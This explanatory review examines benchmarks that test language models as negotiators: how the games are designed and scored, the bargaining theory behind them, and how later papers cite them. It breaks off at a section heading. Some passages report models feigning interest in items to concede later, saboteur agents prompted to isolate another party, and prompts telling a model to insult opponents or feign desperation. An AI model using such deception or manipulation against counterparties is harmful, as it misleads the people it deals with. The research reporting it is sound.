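# Benchmarks of language models as negotiators: bad deals, inconsistent goals, exploitable behaviour and similar strategies

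## What a negotiation test measures, and three meanings of "dominated offer"

A negotiation benchmark is a standard test in which language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, bargain with one another over prices, resources or contract terms, and a program scores the outcome. Researchers began building these tests in 2023, when companies were planning to let models act for customers, which would eventually include negotiating for them. A bargaining game is also a new test each time, whereas a model may have already seen a fixed exam's questions in its training data.

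Four early benchmarks, Scoreable Games, LAMEN, NegotiationArena and AmazonHistoryPrice, are now the usual references for the view that models bargain badly. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites them as showing that models "frequently accept dominated offers", have inconsistent goals, are susceptible to adversarial tactics and show little variety of strategy. "Dominated offer" can mean three different things, and in one of these senses accepting such an offer is not necessarily a mistake. Distinguishing the three requires a few ideas from the economics of bargaining.

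### How a test runs

Each model gets private instructions that give its role, the value it places on each possible outcome, and the goal of doing as well as it can. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) presents NegotiationArena, which includes a buyer-seller game of this kind. The seller's prompt gives a production cost of 40 and the buyer's a willingness to pay of 60, and neither model sees the other's number. The seller names a price first, as if the object were already on sale. The two then take turns until one accepts or ten rounds have passed.

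*Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) introduced LAMEN, a benchmark that replaces the single number with a payoff table. The table lists the weight of each issue, its possible terms and the points each term brings. Before every public message, the model writes a note that the opponent never sees. Play stops when both sides use a fixed agreement phrase or after ten rounds, and both sides get zero if they fail to settle even one issue.

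Scoring is easy once the program has the final terms, but extracting them from free conversation is harder. A price in a message may be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues therefore had their models submit offers, acceptances and withdrawals as software commands, separate from the chat, and made only the commands binding. Davidson and colleagues counted an agreement only when both models' private notes recorded the same terms, because two models can both use the agreement phrase while their notes differ.

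Results also depend on which models are paired. In self-play a model negotiates with a copy of itself, and in cross-play with a different model. When two copies bargain over a single price, one copy's gain is the other's loss, so if they reach a deal, the model's average result is half the surplus whatever the price. Self-play in this setting therefore measures only the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal. Cross-play shows which model gets better terms, but the opening move can distort the result through anchoring, the pull of the first number named on the final terms. Davidson and colleagues had each model play both roles and both starting positions, and averaged the results.

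The design predates large language models. In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), held every year since 2010, programs with private preferences exchange structured offers. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version in ordinary language, with 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people divided books, hats and balls. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced CraigslistBargain, a set of 6,682 human dialogues over real second-hand listings. Both sides saw the listing price, but only the buyer saw a target price.

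### A seller at 40 and a buyer at 60

A party's reservation price is the most it will pay as a buyer or the least it will accept as a seller. It depends on the party's best alternative to agreement, which is the best it can get by walking away. A buyer who can find an equally good object elsewhere for 60 has no reason to pay more than 60 here. In most tests, the prompt instead fixes the reservation price, and walking away is worth zero.

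In the NegotiationArena example, every price from 40 to 60 leaves both sides at least as well off as no sale. That range is the zone of possible agreement. Its width, 20, is the surplus, which is the total gain from a deal. The price determines how the two sides split it.

| Sale price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Buyer's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
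| 65 | −5 | 25 | none: the price is outside the zone |

The two gains add up to 20 in every row, so a score that sums them doesn't show that the sale at 65 is a bad one. Detecting that takes a separate check for individual rationality, which means never agreeing to a deal that leaves one worse off than no deal. Bergemann and colleagues require a negotiator to meet this condition before they consider how much surplus it wins. They formally define the utility of a party that violates its own reservation price as minus infinity.

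If the numbers are reversed, with a seller at 60 and a buyer at 40, there is no zone of agreement, and any deal makes at least one side lose. Of the 600 product listings in the Bergemann study, 200 were of this sort. A high deal rate is a good result on the other 400 listings but a bad one on these, so a rate pooled across all 600 is a poor measure of performance on either group.

### Three things that "dominated" can mean

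Suppose the buyer accepts 65. This deal is worse than no deal, because the buyer loses 5 and would have lost nothing by walking away. To avoid it, the buyer only has to compare the price with their own limit. People make this mistake too. *Avoiding the Agreement Trap*, a study of human negotiators, used a real-estate transaction in which it was wise to walk away, and teams of two or three walked away significantly more often than people negotiating alone.

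Now suppose the seller asks 45 and the buyer answers with 50. This counteroffer is worse for the buyer than the standing offer, because a sale at 50 gives the buyer a gain of 10 and accepting would have given 15. A sale at 50 still respects individual rationality, so a test that looks only for broken reservation prices will miss the error. Bianchi and colleagues call this a bad counteroffer and count how often the buyer's first proposal exceeds the seller's. The buyer can avoid the error without knowing the seller's cost, since both prices are visible. This judgment assumes that price is the only issue. Buyers and sellers in CraigslistBargain often bargained over extras such as free delivery, and a buyer who answers 45 with "50 if you bring it round" may be making a sensible trade.

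The third meaning requires adding a second issue to the example. Suppose the parties also choose between delivery this week and next week, and delivery this week is worth 4 points more to each of them. A sale at 50 gives each side 10 points with delivery next week and 14 with delivery this week. A deal is Pareto-dominated if another possible deal would make at least one side better off and neither worse off, so the sale with later delivery is Pareto-dominated. Yet both parties kept within their reservation prices, and neither answered an offer with something worse for itself.

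When price is the only issue, no deal can be Pareto-dominated, because any change in the price that helps one side hurts the other. Even the sale at 65, which the buyer should never have agreed to, would pass a test of Pareto optimality.

The gains a pair of negotiators can miss therefore depend on the kind of issue they face. Davidson and colleagues illustrate the kinds with a shared pizza. If Alice and Bob are both hungry, their interests in the slices are opposed, and the issue is distributive. If both like cheese, their interests coincide, and the amount of cheese is a compatible issue. A game is integrative when the parties weigh issues differently and can gain by trading one against another. For example, Bob cares more about a thick crust than Alice does, so he can give up slices to get one.

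The same thing can happen between the seller and the buyer. Say a warranty is worth 8 to the buyer and costs the seller 3. A sale at 50 without the warranty gives each side 10. A sale at 55 with it gives the buyer 13 and the seller 12. The two sides disagree about the price and the warranty when each is considered separately, but both do better by settling them together.

Sensible parties can agree to a Pareto-dominated deal because neither can see the other's preferences, and each may guess them wrongly. To find a better deal, at least one of them has to learn what the other wants. Asking does not always help, because an honest answer can weaken a party's position. For example, a buyer who admits to wanting early delivery gives the seller a reason to charge for it. Lewis and colleagues found that their trained models sometimes feigned interest in an item worth nothing to them so that they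 could concede it later.

In their human dialogues, only 76.9% of the agreed deals were Pareto optimal, so in nearly one deal in four, one side could have done better without the other doing worse. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, similarly reviewed 32 psychology experiments and found that people with compatible interests often fail to notice them and settle for terms worse for both. Some did so even after realising that their interests were compatible, so hidden preferences are not the whole explanation. Still, a Pareto-dominated deal between two models is evidence about the pair and the information they had. Attributing the deal to one model requires further evidence, such as a comparison with how other negotiators do in the same game.

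The rate of Pareto-optimal deals can also make a stubborn negotiator look better than it is, because it leaves out talks that failed. When Lewis and colleagues tested their agents against people, the version trained only to imitate human dialogue reached agreement 76.5% of the time, and 66.2% of its deals were Pareto optimal. The version trained and programmed to maximise its own score reached agreement only 57.2% of the time, but 82.4% of its deals were Pareto optimal.

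### Worthwhile deals that fail without a mistake

If the seller at 40 and the buyer at 60 part without a sale, they lose 20 points of surplus, but not necessarily because they negotiated badly. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied bargaining in which each side's value is private and neither can be sure beforehand that a worthwhile trade exists. They proved that when both parties play to their own advantage, no set of bargaining rules can secure every worthwhile trade unless an outsider pays a subsidy or some party, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part.

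A buyer and seller can fail to agree on a deal that would benefit both, because each has an incentive to shade. A buyer who values the object at 60 gets a better price by bargaining as if it were worth less, and a seller with a cost of 40 gets one by bargaining as if the cost were higher. They still reach a deal when the surplus is large, but often fail to when it is small.

An example in the same paper shows the size of the effect. Each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and both sides write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two prices. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the seller asks two thirds of its value plus 25, and the buyer bids two thirds of its value plus 8.3. The seller with a value of 40 then asks 51.7 and the buyer with a value of 60 bids 48.3,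 so they don't trade. Trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules would give a larger total gain on average in this case. Even so, the 25-point threshold means that only about 56% of the worthwhile trades go through. These produce about 84% of the possible gain, because the trades that fail would have produced the smallest gains. Negotiators can therefore play faultlessly and still have a deal rate well below 100%, and they can score higher on the share of possible surplus realised than on the share of deals made.

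Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that when the buyer's and seller's values are private and independent, the best voluntary and self-financing scheme secures at least half of the possible gains, whatever the distributions of those values. In some cases it can do no better than half. Earlier work had only placed the guaranteed share between 0.317 and 0.736.

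Whether this excuses a model depends on how the test sets costs and values. In one set of experiments, Bianchi and colleagues drew the seller's cost from between 20 and 40 and the buyer's value from between 60 and 80. Because these ranges do not overlap, a price of 50 suits every pair and the theorem does not apply, although a model given only its own number lacks the information to establish this. Bergemann and colleagues used overlapping ranges, which left about 35% of their scenarios with no zone of possible agreement. They cite the theorem as context for their finding that even the strongest models leave some gains unrealised.

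The theorem also assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to a party at every level of wealth and risk. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade becomes possible when risk aversion or wealth effects are large enough. Tests that score each unit of price as one point make the same assumption as the theorem, but they cannot guarantee that the models bargain in their own interest. For example, two models that told each other their reservation prices and split the difference would complete every worthwhile trade, but either would lose money to an opponent that lied.

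## The four early benchmarks and what each one measured

Four research groups published these benchmarks between September 2023 and February 2024. All four tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time, but in very different games. In AmazonHistoryPrice, two models haggle over the price of one product. In NegotiationArena, they also divide a sum of money and swap resources. LAMEN adds a second issue, so a deal can be better for both sides than a plain compromise. In Scoreable Games, six parties, two with veto power, negotiate over five issues. A mistake that is common in one game may be impossible in another.

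### Haggling over one price

In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (2023), Fu, Peng and colleagues had two models bargain over a balloon for between 10 and 20 dollars and studied whether feedback from another model improved the price. In *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (2024), Xia, He and colleagues had models bargain over 930 real products in 18 categories, from electronics to books. They collected the products in November 2023 from camelcamelcamel, a website that tracks Amazon prices.

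Amazon does not publish its costs, so Xia and colleagues derived the reservation prices from each product's price history. They used the lowest recorded price as the seller's cost, reasoning that Amazon's deepest discount over many years would be close to its cost. They used the highest recorded price as the list price, which both sides see, and set the buyer's budget at 80% of it. For a memory card with a high of $39.99 and a low of $14.99, the buyer's budget is $31.99 and the surplus is $17. The lowest price only approximates Amazon's real cost, but the scoring is still valid because the seller is told that this price is its cost.

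Of the 930 products, 44 (about 5%) had never sold for less than 80% of their highest price. Their cost is at or above the buyer's budget, so no deal can benefit both sides. Xia and colleagues chose the factor of 0.8 to keep that share small, because they expected models to behave erratically when no sensible deal exists. In a trial with a factor of 0.4, about 70% of the valid sessions were of this kind. At 0.8, AmazonHistoryPrice mainly tests whether a model can get a good price when a deal is possible, and it has few cases that test whether a model will walk away when no sensible deal exists.

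The buyer moves first. On each turn a model writes a private thought, a short message and an action from a fixed set, such as making an offer, accepting one or quitting. The other side sees only the message and the action. The prompt tells the buyer to pay less than its budget or quit, and the seller to agree only to prices above its cost.

In NegotiationArena's price game, the seller makes the first offer, so any anchoring comes from the seller rather than the buyer. Throughout their main comparison of models, Bianchi and colleagues set the object's value at 40 for the seller and 60 for the buyer. They therefore recorded many conversations about the same bargain, whereas Xia and colleagues recorded one conversation about each of many products. The buyer has 100 units of an invented currency, so it can pay more than the object is worth to it. In a further experiment, Bianchi and colleagues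 swapped the two values.

On every turn in NegotiationArena, the model fills in tagged fields for its name, resources, goal, reasoning, answer to the last offer, message to the opponent and new proposal. The program hides the resources, goal and reasoning from the opponent. Bianchi and colleagues made the models restate their resources and goals every turn because the models sometimes invented new ones. This reduces errors, but the benchmark therefore measures how well a model keeps to its goal only when it has to repeat that goal every turn.

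### Dividing money and swapping resources

NegotiationArena's other two games have no reservation prices. One is a longer version of the ultimatum game, which economists use to study fairness. In the classic form, one player receives a sum of money and proposes a split, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing, so a player who cares only about money should accept any positive amount. Bianchi and colleagues gave the first player $100 and allowed up to eight rounds, in which either player could accept an offer or make a counteroffer.

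In the resource exchange game, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other with 5 of X and 25 of Y. Each player's goal is to maximise its total resources, again within eight rounds. Trade cannot benefit both players under this goal, even though each has plenty of what the other lacks, because it moves units between them without creating any. The two totals always add up to 60, so if one player ends with 33 units, the other has 27, three fewer than it would have kept by refusing to trade.

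Bianchi and colleagues define a win in this game as ending with more resources than the opponent, and leave ties out of the win rate. Every win therefore requires the loser to accept a deal worse than no deal, at least if each unit counts the same. They note that the goal is very general and that a model might want to diversify its holdings, but a balanced holding earns no extra points. A high win rate depends as much on the opponent's willingness to give units away as on the winner's skill.

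### Two issues, and then five

Davidson and colleagues built LAMEN around a landlord and a tenant negotiating a rental agreement. The rent can be anything from $500 to $1,500 in steps of $100. As it goes up, the landlord's payoff rises from 0 to 10 points and the tenant's falls from 10 to 0. The lease can run from 6 to 36 months, and both sides score more for a longer one. Each game covers one or two such issues, and in some games the two sides weight the issues differently. Davidson and colleagues stopped at two issues because some models could not complete games with more.

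The prompts limit the private notes and the messages to 64 words each. Each note must end with the terms the model would accept on each issue, in a machine-readable format. Before an offer, the researchers also asked each model what terms it thought the other side would accept. They compared both lists with the offers that followed to get two measures of what they call faithfulness.

Scoreable Games is much larger. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts it from a role-play exercise used to teach negotiation. In one version, a company wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. It negotiates with the ministry that would pay a grant, an environmental group, the local workers' union, neighbouring cities and the city's governor. The six parties have to settle the size of the grant (four options), the location of the buildings (three),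 the level of environmental protection (three), compensation for the neighbouring cities (five) and the share of jobs reserved for the union (four). These options combine into 720 possible deals.

Each party has a secret score for each option, and the most it can get from a whole deal is 100. For the company, the largest grant is worth 35 points, and paying the neighbouring cities nothing is worth 23. The environmental group scores only on the environmental issues, so it can support other parties' wishes on the rest without losing points, in return for their help. Each party also has a minimum score, 55 for the company, which works like a reservation price for the whole package.

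A deal succeeds if it meets the minimum scores of at least five of the six parties, including the company and the ministry, which hold vetoes. About 55 of the 720 possible deals succeed, or about one in 13, and only 12 satisfy all six parties. Raising the minimum scores makes the game harder, and the researchers ran versions with 30 and 17 successful deals. They also had a language model write three new games, which they edited by hand and scored themselves.

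The company opens with its ideal deal, and 24 rounds follow. Each round is a single turn by one party, so each party speaks four times, in an order that changes at random. A model sees the six most recent messages and the private plan it wrote on its previous turn. After the last round, the company proposes a final deal, and the program compares it with each party's minimum score. The other parties don't vote on this deal, so they can influence it only through what they proposed and supported earlier.

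Abdelnabi and colleagues wrote three versions of the instructions. In the cooperative version, which they call "compromising", they tell every party to accommodate the others and to prefer any deal above its minimum score to no deal. In the greedy version, they tell one or two parties to maximise their own score while still aiming for agreement. In the adversarial version, one party is a saboteur that does best if the talks fail. The researchers suggest that it isolate another party by pushing for deals which that party will oppose but others might support. In some runs they named the victim, and in others they let the saboteur choose. The other parties do not know that they are dealing with a greedy or hostile player.

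### Who plays whom, and how often

Xia and colleagues had each of their 14 models play the buyer and then the seller against the same opponent, ChatGPT (the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5). They chose ChatGPT because it completed 94.3% of its sessions in the required format and, in their judgment, behaved more like a person than the other models. A fixed opponent makes it easy to rank models, but the ranking shows which models do best against that opponent, with whatever weaknesses it has.

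Bianchi and colleagues instead paired their models with one another. In each scenario, they ran 60 games for every pair with one model going first and 60 with the other going first. Davidson and colleagues used both self-play and cross-play, but a model first had to qualify by reaching at least one agreement in ten games against a copy of itself, which Meta's Llama 2 models failed to do. In Scoreable Games, one model usually plays all six parties, although Abdelnabi and colleagues also ran groups that mixed GPT-3.5 with GPT-4.

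Cost kept the number of repetitions low in some of these experiments. Davidson and colleagues averaged their results over at least 25 runs for most models but only about 15 for GPT-4, and Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each experiment 20 times. If a model's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of its measured rate is about 11 percentage points over 20 independent runs and about 6 over 60. Small differences between models in Scoreable Games may therefore be due to chance.

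| Benchmark | Parties and subject | Length | Models | Opponents | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmazonHistoryPrice | Buyer and seller; the price of one product | Fixed limit on turns | 14, including GPT-4, ChatGPT, Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen | Always ChatGPT | Deal rate; total profit relative to the surplus; share of all profit |
| NegotiationArena | Two players; a price, $100 to divide, or resources to exchange | 10 rounds for the price game, 8 for the others | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Claude 2.1 | Every ordered pair, 60 games each | Win rate without ties; average payoff |
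| LAMEN | Landlord and tenant; one or two issues | 10 rounds | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Google's chat-bison, Cohere's command and command-light | Self-play and cross-play | Deal rate; payoff from 0 to 1; match between notes and offers; obedience to instructions |
| Scoreable Games | Six parties; five issues | 24 single turns and a final proposal | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mixtral | Usually one model in all six roles | Share of games with a successful final deal; proposals below a party's own minimum; leaked secrets |

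The benchmarks also score failures differently. LAMEN has two versions of its payoff score, one that counts failed talks as zero and one that leaves them out. Xia and colleagues add up each model's normalized profit (its profit divided by the gap between budget and cost) over all sessions that ended in the correct format. As buyers, GPT-4 had 851 such sessions and Mistral's open model Mixtral had 505. Because the score is a sum, a model that often breaks the format has fewer chances to gain or lose money, so its total stays closer to zero.

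Each group also adjusted its prompts or settings with particular models in mind. Bianchi and colleagues rewrote their prompts to help Claude, which had struggled with the instructions, and they describe the result as slightly biased towards Claude. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried several ways of structuring a model's private reasoning, chose the one that worked best for GPT-4 and used it for the other models too. Davidson and colleagues chose their settings mostly from trials with GPT-3.5. They also showed the round number in every prompt, because GPT-4 often kept haggling over small differences until time ran out. This raised GPT-4's deal rate by almost 50% and made little difference to GPT-3.5's.

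The models in the table are now outdated, but researchers still use the AmazonHistoryPrice data. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) reports 800 negotiations over these products, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on both sides, and uses the same kinds of score. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) uses only the prices and descriptions, in a newer test with its own opponents and measures. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) splits the 930 products into 802 for training a model and 128 for testing it. This reuse makes it more likely that a model's training data included part of the test. The conversations are new each time, but the products and their price histories have been public since 2024, and if a model has memorized a product's lowest price, it has the seller's cost.

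*Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined separate skills at each stage of a negotiation, such as understanding the dialogue and inferring the partner's motives. Some other early tests had models play whole games.

### Checking what later papers attribute to each benchmark

Bergemann and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, link each common failure to one benchmark. They credit LAMEN with showing that models often accept dominated offers and lose track of their goals, and AmazonHistoryPrice with measuring susceptibility to adversarial tactics. They cite NegotiationArena for limited strategic diversity and Scoreable Games for inconsistent behaviour across repeated interactions. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes the first three benchmarks in much the same way, but Scoreable Games differently. Most of these attributions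 do not match what the original papers measured, although another of the four papers often supports the same finding.

**Dominated offers.** Davidson and colleagues did not count how often models accepted dominated offers in any of the three senses. In the rental games whose payoff tables they print, an agreement can't be worse than no agreement, because the lowest payoff for any term is 0 and failed talks also bring 0. The prompt forbids deals worth less than zero, but no such deal exists in these games. They also did not count counteroffers worse than the standing offer. They did find that models with shared interests often settled for less than both could have had, which is evidence of Pareto-dominated deals, but they measured this as an average payoff, which doesn't show how often models accept such deals.

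AmazonHistoryPrice is the better source for deals worse than no deal. All 14 models made an overall loss as buyers, which can happen only if they agreed to prices above their budgets. Buyers in NegotiationArena's reversed price game also paid more than the object was worth to them. Bianchi and colleagues also counted counteroffers worse than the standing offer, though only for GPT-4. From their own experiments, Bergemann and colleagues report that newer models also accept losing deals, so the wrong citation does not undermine the claim.

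**Inconsistent goals.** LAMEN is more fairly credited with measuring this problem. Davidson and colleagues checked whether a model offered terms worse than those it had just listed as acceptable in its private note. Every model sometimes did, but none did in most cases. This shows a mismatch between a model's stated limits and its next offer, which is narrower than a failure to keep the same goal through a negotiation. NegotiationArena reports a plainer case of a lost goal. In a fifth of its price games, GPT-3.5 mistook its production cost of 40 for the price at which it was supposed to sell.

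Xia and colleagues did not test adversarial tactics. Their models negotiated against ChatGPT with an ordinary prompt that contained no instruction to deceive, threaten or pressure the other side. The closest thing to a test was a method they designed to help weak buyers. A formula sets the buyer's offers, starting at half the budget and rising in equal steps towards the full budget, and the language model only puts each offer into words. For the memory card with a budget of $31.99, the first offer would be about $16. Buyers that used this method got far better prices, and Xia and colleagues concluded that the ChatGPT seller was vulnerable. But starting low and conceding slowly is normal haggling, so the result shows that the seller conceded too much to a patient buyer, not how it would respond to manipulation.

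Xia and colleagues did find violations of rationality, but these occurred against an ordinary opponent, not "under adversarial tactics" as Albayaydh and Zhao write. Two of the other benchmarks do test hostile or manipulative behaviour. Bianchi and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to insult its opponent or feign desperation, and compared the results with those under its usual prompt. Abdelnabi and colleagues did something similar with greedy parties and saboteurs.

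Scoreable Games averages results over 20 runs, each of which begins with an empty history. The runs are therefore not a repeated game in the game-theory sense, in which the same players meet again and can respond to what happened before.

Bergemann and colleagues may instead have meant that the models were inconsistent from turn to turn within one negotiation. In that sense, "inconsistent strategic behavior" is a reasonable description of GPT-3.5 but a poor one of GPT-4, the main subject of the study. GPT-4 mostly behaved as its role required. It favoured options that scored well for its party, and it made different proposals when told to be greedy or hostile. GPT-3.5 often proposed deals below its own minimum score, and it failed to act on its instructions when it played a saboteur.

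Albayaydh and Zhao's description of this benchmark is closer to the original. They write that models of GPT-4's class show meaningful negotiating ability that carries over to other versions of the game. GPT-4 did about as well when the researchers changed the names and the story, and its success rate on the three new games ranged from 65% to 86%. It did much worse when they made the same game harder by raising the minimum scores, and it succeeded 30% of the time when only 17 deals would pass.

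**Limited strategic diversity.** None of the four papers measures how varied the models' strategies are. Bianchi and colleagues observed that buyers and sellers tended to split the difference between the last two offers, but they studied this only in GPT-4, so the finding can't show whether strategies vary across models. In their comparisons between models, all the models got similar prices as sellers, but GPT-4 got noticeably lower prices than the others as a buyer. In the ultimatum game, the Claude models' opening offers were about $10 lower than those of the GPT models.

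AmazonHistoryPrice offers slightly better evidence that models use similar strategies, because Xia and colleagues recorded each buyer's opening offer. Each of the 14 models opened, on average, at 81% or more of its budget, whereas a human volunteer, one of the researchers, averaged 69% across 20 products. But the opening offer is only one feature of strategy, and the human figure comes from one person. A more recent benchmark, *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to expect differences between models. In negotiation exercises from business-school courses, models differed in how well they followed instructions, how accurately they calculated and how deceptive they seemed to a judge.

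The agreement between the two later papers adds little support to the claim about diversity, because their shared wording makes it unlikely that two groups read the NegotiationArena paper separately and reached the same conclusion. Both describe NegotiationArena as a "multi-domain evaluation platform" and use the phrase "limited strategic diversity across models". Albayaydh and Zhao, who wrote four months after Bergemann and colleagues, may have taken the description from their paper. They mention concurrent work on training language models for bilateral trade with private information, which is the subject of that paper and almost its title. Both papers may also have taken the description from an earlier one.

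## Agreeing to deals worse than no deal

Early models often accepted prices they had been instructed to refuse. In one AmazonHistoryPrice session from early 2024, Meta's Llama 2 70B was buying the memory card described earlier, with a budget of $31.99. It opened at $30 and then offered $32, one cent over its budget. When the seller asked for $34.50, it accepted and described the price in its private note as a good compromise.

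### How AmazonHistoryPrice scores a deal

Xia and colleagues use normalized profit so that they can compare deals on cheap and expensive products. For a budget B, a cost C and a deal price D, the formulas are:

- buyer: (B − D) / |B − C|
- seller: (D − C) / |B − C|

If the talks end without a deal, both sides score zero. The buyer of the memory card overspent by $2.51 and scored −0.15, while the seller scored 1.15.

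The vertical bars make the gap positive even when the cost exceeds the budget. They are unnecessary in standard bargaining theory, which assumes that a worthwhile deal exists. If a buyer with a budget of 40 pays 50 to a seller with a cost of 60, both score −0.5. Without the bars, the buyer would score −10 divided by −20, or +0.5, despite losing money.

The two sides' scores for a deal always add up to 1 when a zone of agreement exists and to −1 when none exists. One side's total and the number of deals therefore determine the other side's total. A buyer can score more than 1 on a deal only if the seller sells below cost, but a buyer's losses have no limit.

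The table gives the totals for five of the 14 models, each playing against ChatGPT, and the number of deals on products with no zone of agreement. These counts are calculated from the percentages that Xia and colleagues report and leave out sessions that broke the required format.

| Model | Total as buyer | Deals as buyer with no zone of agreement | Total as seller | Deals as seller with no zone of agreement |
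|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −33.81 | 3 of 44 | +1,178.15 | 18 of 44 |
| Mistral-7B | −89.17 | 16 of 38 | +526.50 | 36 of 39 |
| ChatGPT | −164.52 | 8 of 42 | +440.52 | 8 of 42 |
| Baichuan2-13B | −216.67 | 6 of 26 | −211.92 | 26 of 40 |
| Qwen-7B | −753.16 | 11 of 32 | +92.86 | 15 of 41 |

GPT-4 lost the least of any buyer, about 0.11 per deal, compared with about 0.56 for ChatGPT and 1.9 for Qwen-7B. Qwen-7B's losses reflect a different mistake from Llama 2's with the memory card. In 99% of its conversations as a buyer, it confused its role with the seller's from the start, so it often tried to raise the price. Qwen-14B made the same mistake in 95% of conversations and Baichuan2-13B in 69%.

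As sellers, all the models except Baichuan2-13B made a profit overall. GPT-4 scored about 1.3 per deal on products with a zone of agreement. Since a seller can score more than 1 only if the buyer overspends, the ChatGPT buyer must often have gone over its budget.

Xia and colleagues conclude that buying is harder than selling. They argue that a buyer has to understand what a budget is and win over a seller who tends to refuse offers. But the limits they chose also make the buyer's task harder. The budget is 80% of the list price, while the seller's cost averages 51% of it, so a deal close to the list price exceeds the buyer's budget but leaves the seller with a large profit.

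Xia and colleagues varied the budget in a trial with Mistral-7B as the buyer. The model's total was −75.98 with the budget at 80% of the list price, +123.53 at 100% and +180.12 at 120%. The change of sign suggests that many of its losing deals were at prices between 80% and 100% of the list price. These deals broke an explicit instruction, but their prices were not absurd for the products.

### Why a negative total is not a count of bad deals

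Suppose a buyer with a budget of $80 pays $90 to a seller whose cost is $78. The gap between budget and cost is $2, so the buyer's score is −10/2, or −5. If the same buyer pays $60 to a seller whose cost is $40, the buyer's score is 20/40, or +0.5. One deal like the first cancels ten like the second, even though the buyer gains $200 on those ten and loses only $10 on the bad one.

A negative total could therefore come from many slightly overpriced deals or from a few on products where budget and cost were close together, so it doesn't show how often a buyer exceeded its budget. In the table above, Mistral-7B has a better total than ChatGPT but made twice as many deals on products with no zone of agreement.

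One sale shows how large the distortion can be. Baichuan2-13B, as a buyer, gave the list price of an Apple Watch as $9 instead of $399, and the ChatGPT seller accepted the error and sold it for $29. The buyer's budget was $319.20 and the seller's cost was $329, a gap of only $9.80, so the buyer scored 29.6. Baichuan2-13B was the only buyer with a positive total (+21.17) on products with no zone of agreement, but without this sale its total would have been about −8.4.

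Xia and colleagues give few direct counts of how often buyers went over budget. They write that Mixtral, the second-best buyer, made a negative profit in more than half of its sessions. This can be true only of the sessions that ended in a deal, because just 156 of its 505 valid sessions did and the rest scored zero. On that reading, Mixtral went over budget in at least 79 sessions.

Products with no zone of agreement provide a clearer count. When the 14 models were buyers, 121 of 482 sessions over these products (25%) ended in a deal. When they were sellers, 286 of 471 (61%) did. The model under test was not always the one that lost. For example, GPT-4 made a profit of 25.02 over its 18 deals as a seller, so the ChatGPT buyer lost 43.02. Mistral-7B, however, lost 42.95 over its 36 deals as a seller, and the ChatGPT buyer came out slightly ahead.

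Some of the sellers' losses came from misreading numbers. Baichuan2-13B was selling a drone that cost $959, and ChatGPT offered $800. The seller proposed $95, then $85, and finally sold the drone for $80. In its private notes, it read an offer of $850 as $85 and recorded this as more than the cost.

### A formula that keeps the buyer within its budget

Xia and colleagues call their formula-based method for weak buyers, mentioned earlier, OG-Narrator (short for "offer generator" and "narrator"). At turn t of a negotiation with at most T turns, it works as follows:

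1. The program calculates a price p = (0.5 + 0.5t/T)B, where B is the budget.
2. If the seller's latest offer is no higher than p, the buyer accepts it. Otherwise, the buyer bids p.
3. The language model receives this decision and the conversation so far, and writes a message to go with it.

If T is 10 and the count starts at zero, the buyer of the memory card reaches $23.99 on its sixth turn and $30.39 on its last. The buyer cannot overspend because it never bids or accepts more than p, which never exceeds the budget. The model has not learned to respect a budget, since it no longer decides how much to bid or accept.

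The method turned every buyer's loss into a large gain, with Qwen-7B going from −753.16 to +975.33. Xia and colleagues also tried Phi-2, a small Microsoft model without any chat training. On its own, Phi-2 completed only 47 sessions in the required format, with a total of −1.58. With OG-Narrator, it completed 890, with a total of +2,015.98.

These gains are too large to come from good bargaining alone. Phi-2 averaged a score of 2.5 over 746 deals on products with a zone of agreement. A score above 1 means that the seller sold below cost, so the ChatGPT seller must often have sold at a loss even when it could have made a profit.

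The results on products with no zone of agreement are more direct evidence. The buyer could not go over its budget, so every deal was a sale below cost. ChatGPT made a deal in 38 of 43 of these sessions (88%) against Phi-2 with OG-Narrator. Across all seven models that used OG-Narrator, ChatGPT made a deal in 221 of 287 (77%).

Xia and colleagues chose ChatGPT as the standard opponent partly because it rarely accepted irrational deals. They based this on a trial with 20 products, in which ChatGPT had only two sessions with no zone of agreement. In the full benchmark, ChatGPT reached a deal in only 8 of 42 such sessions when it played both sides. They do not explain why the ChatGPT seller agreed so much more often when OG-Narrator was the buyer. The seller may have had more opportunities to agree because an OG-Narrator buyer never quits.

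### Proposals below a party's own minimum

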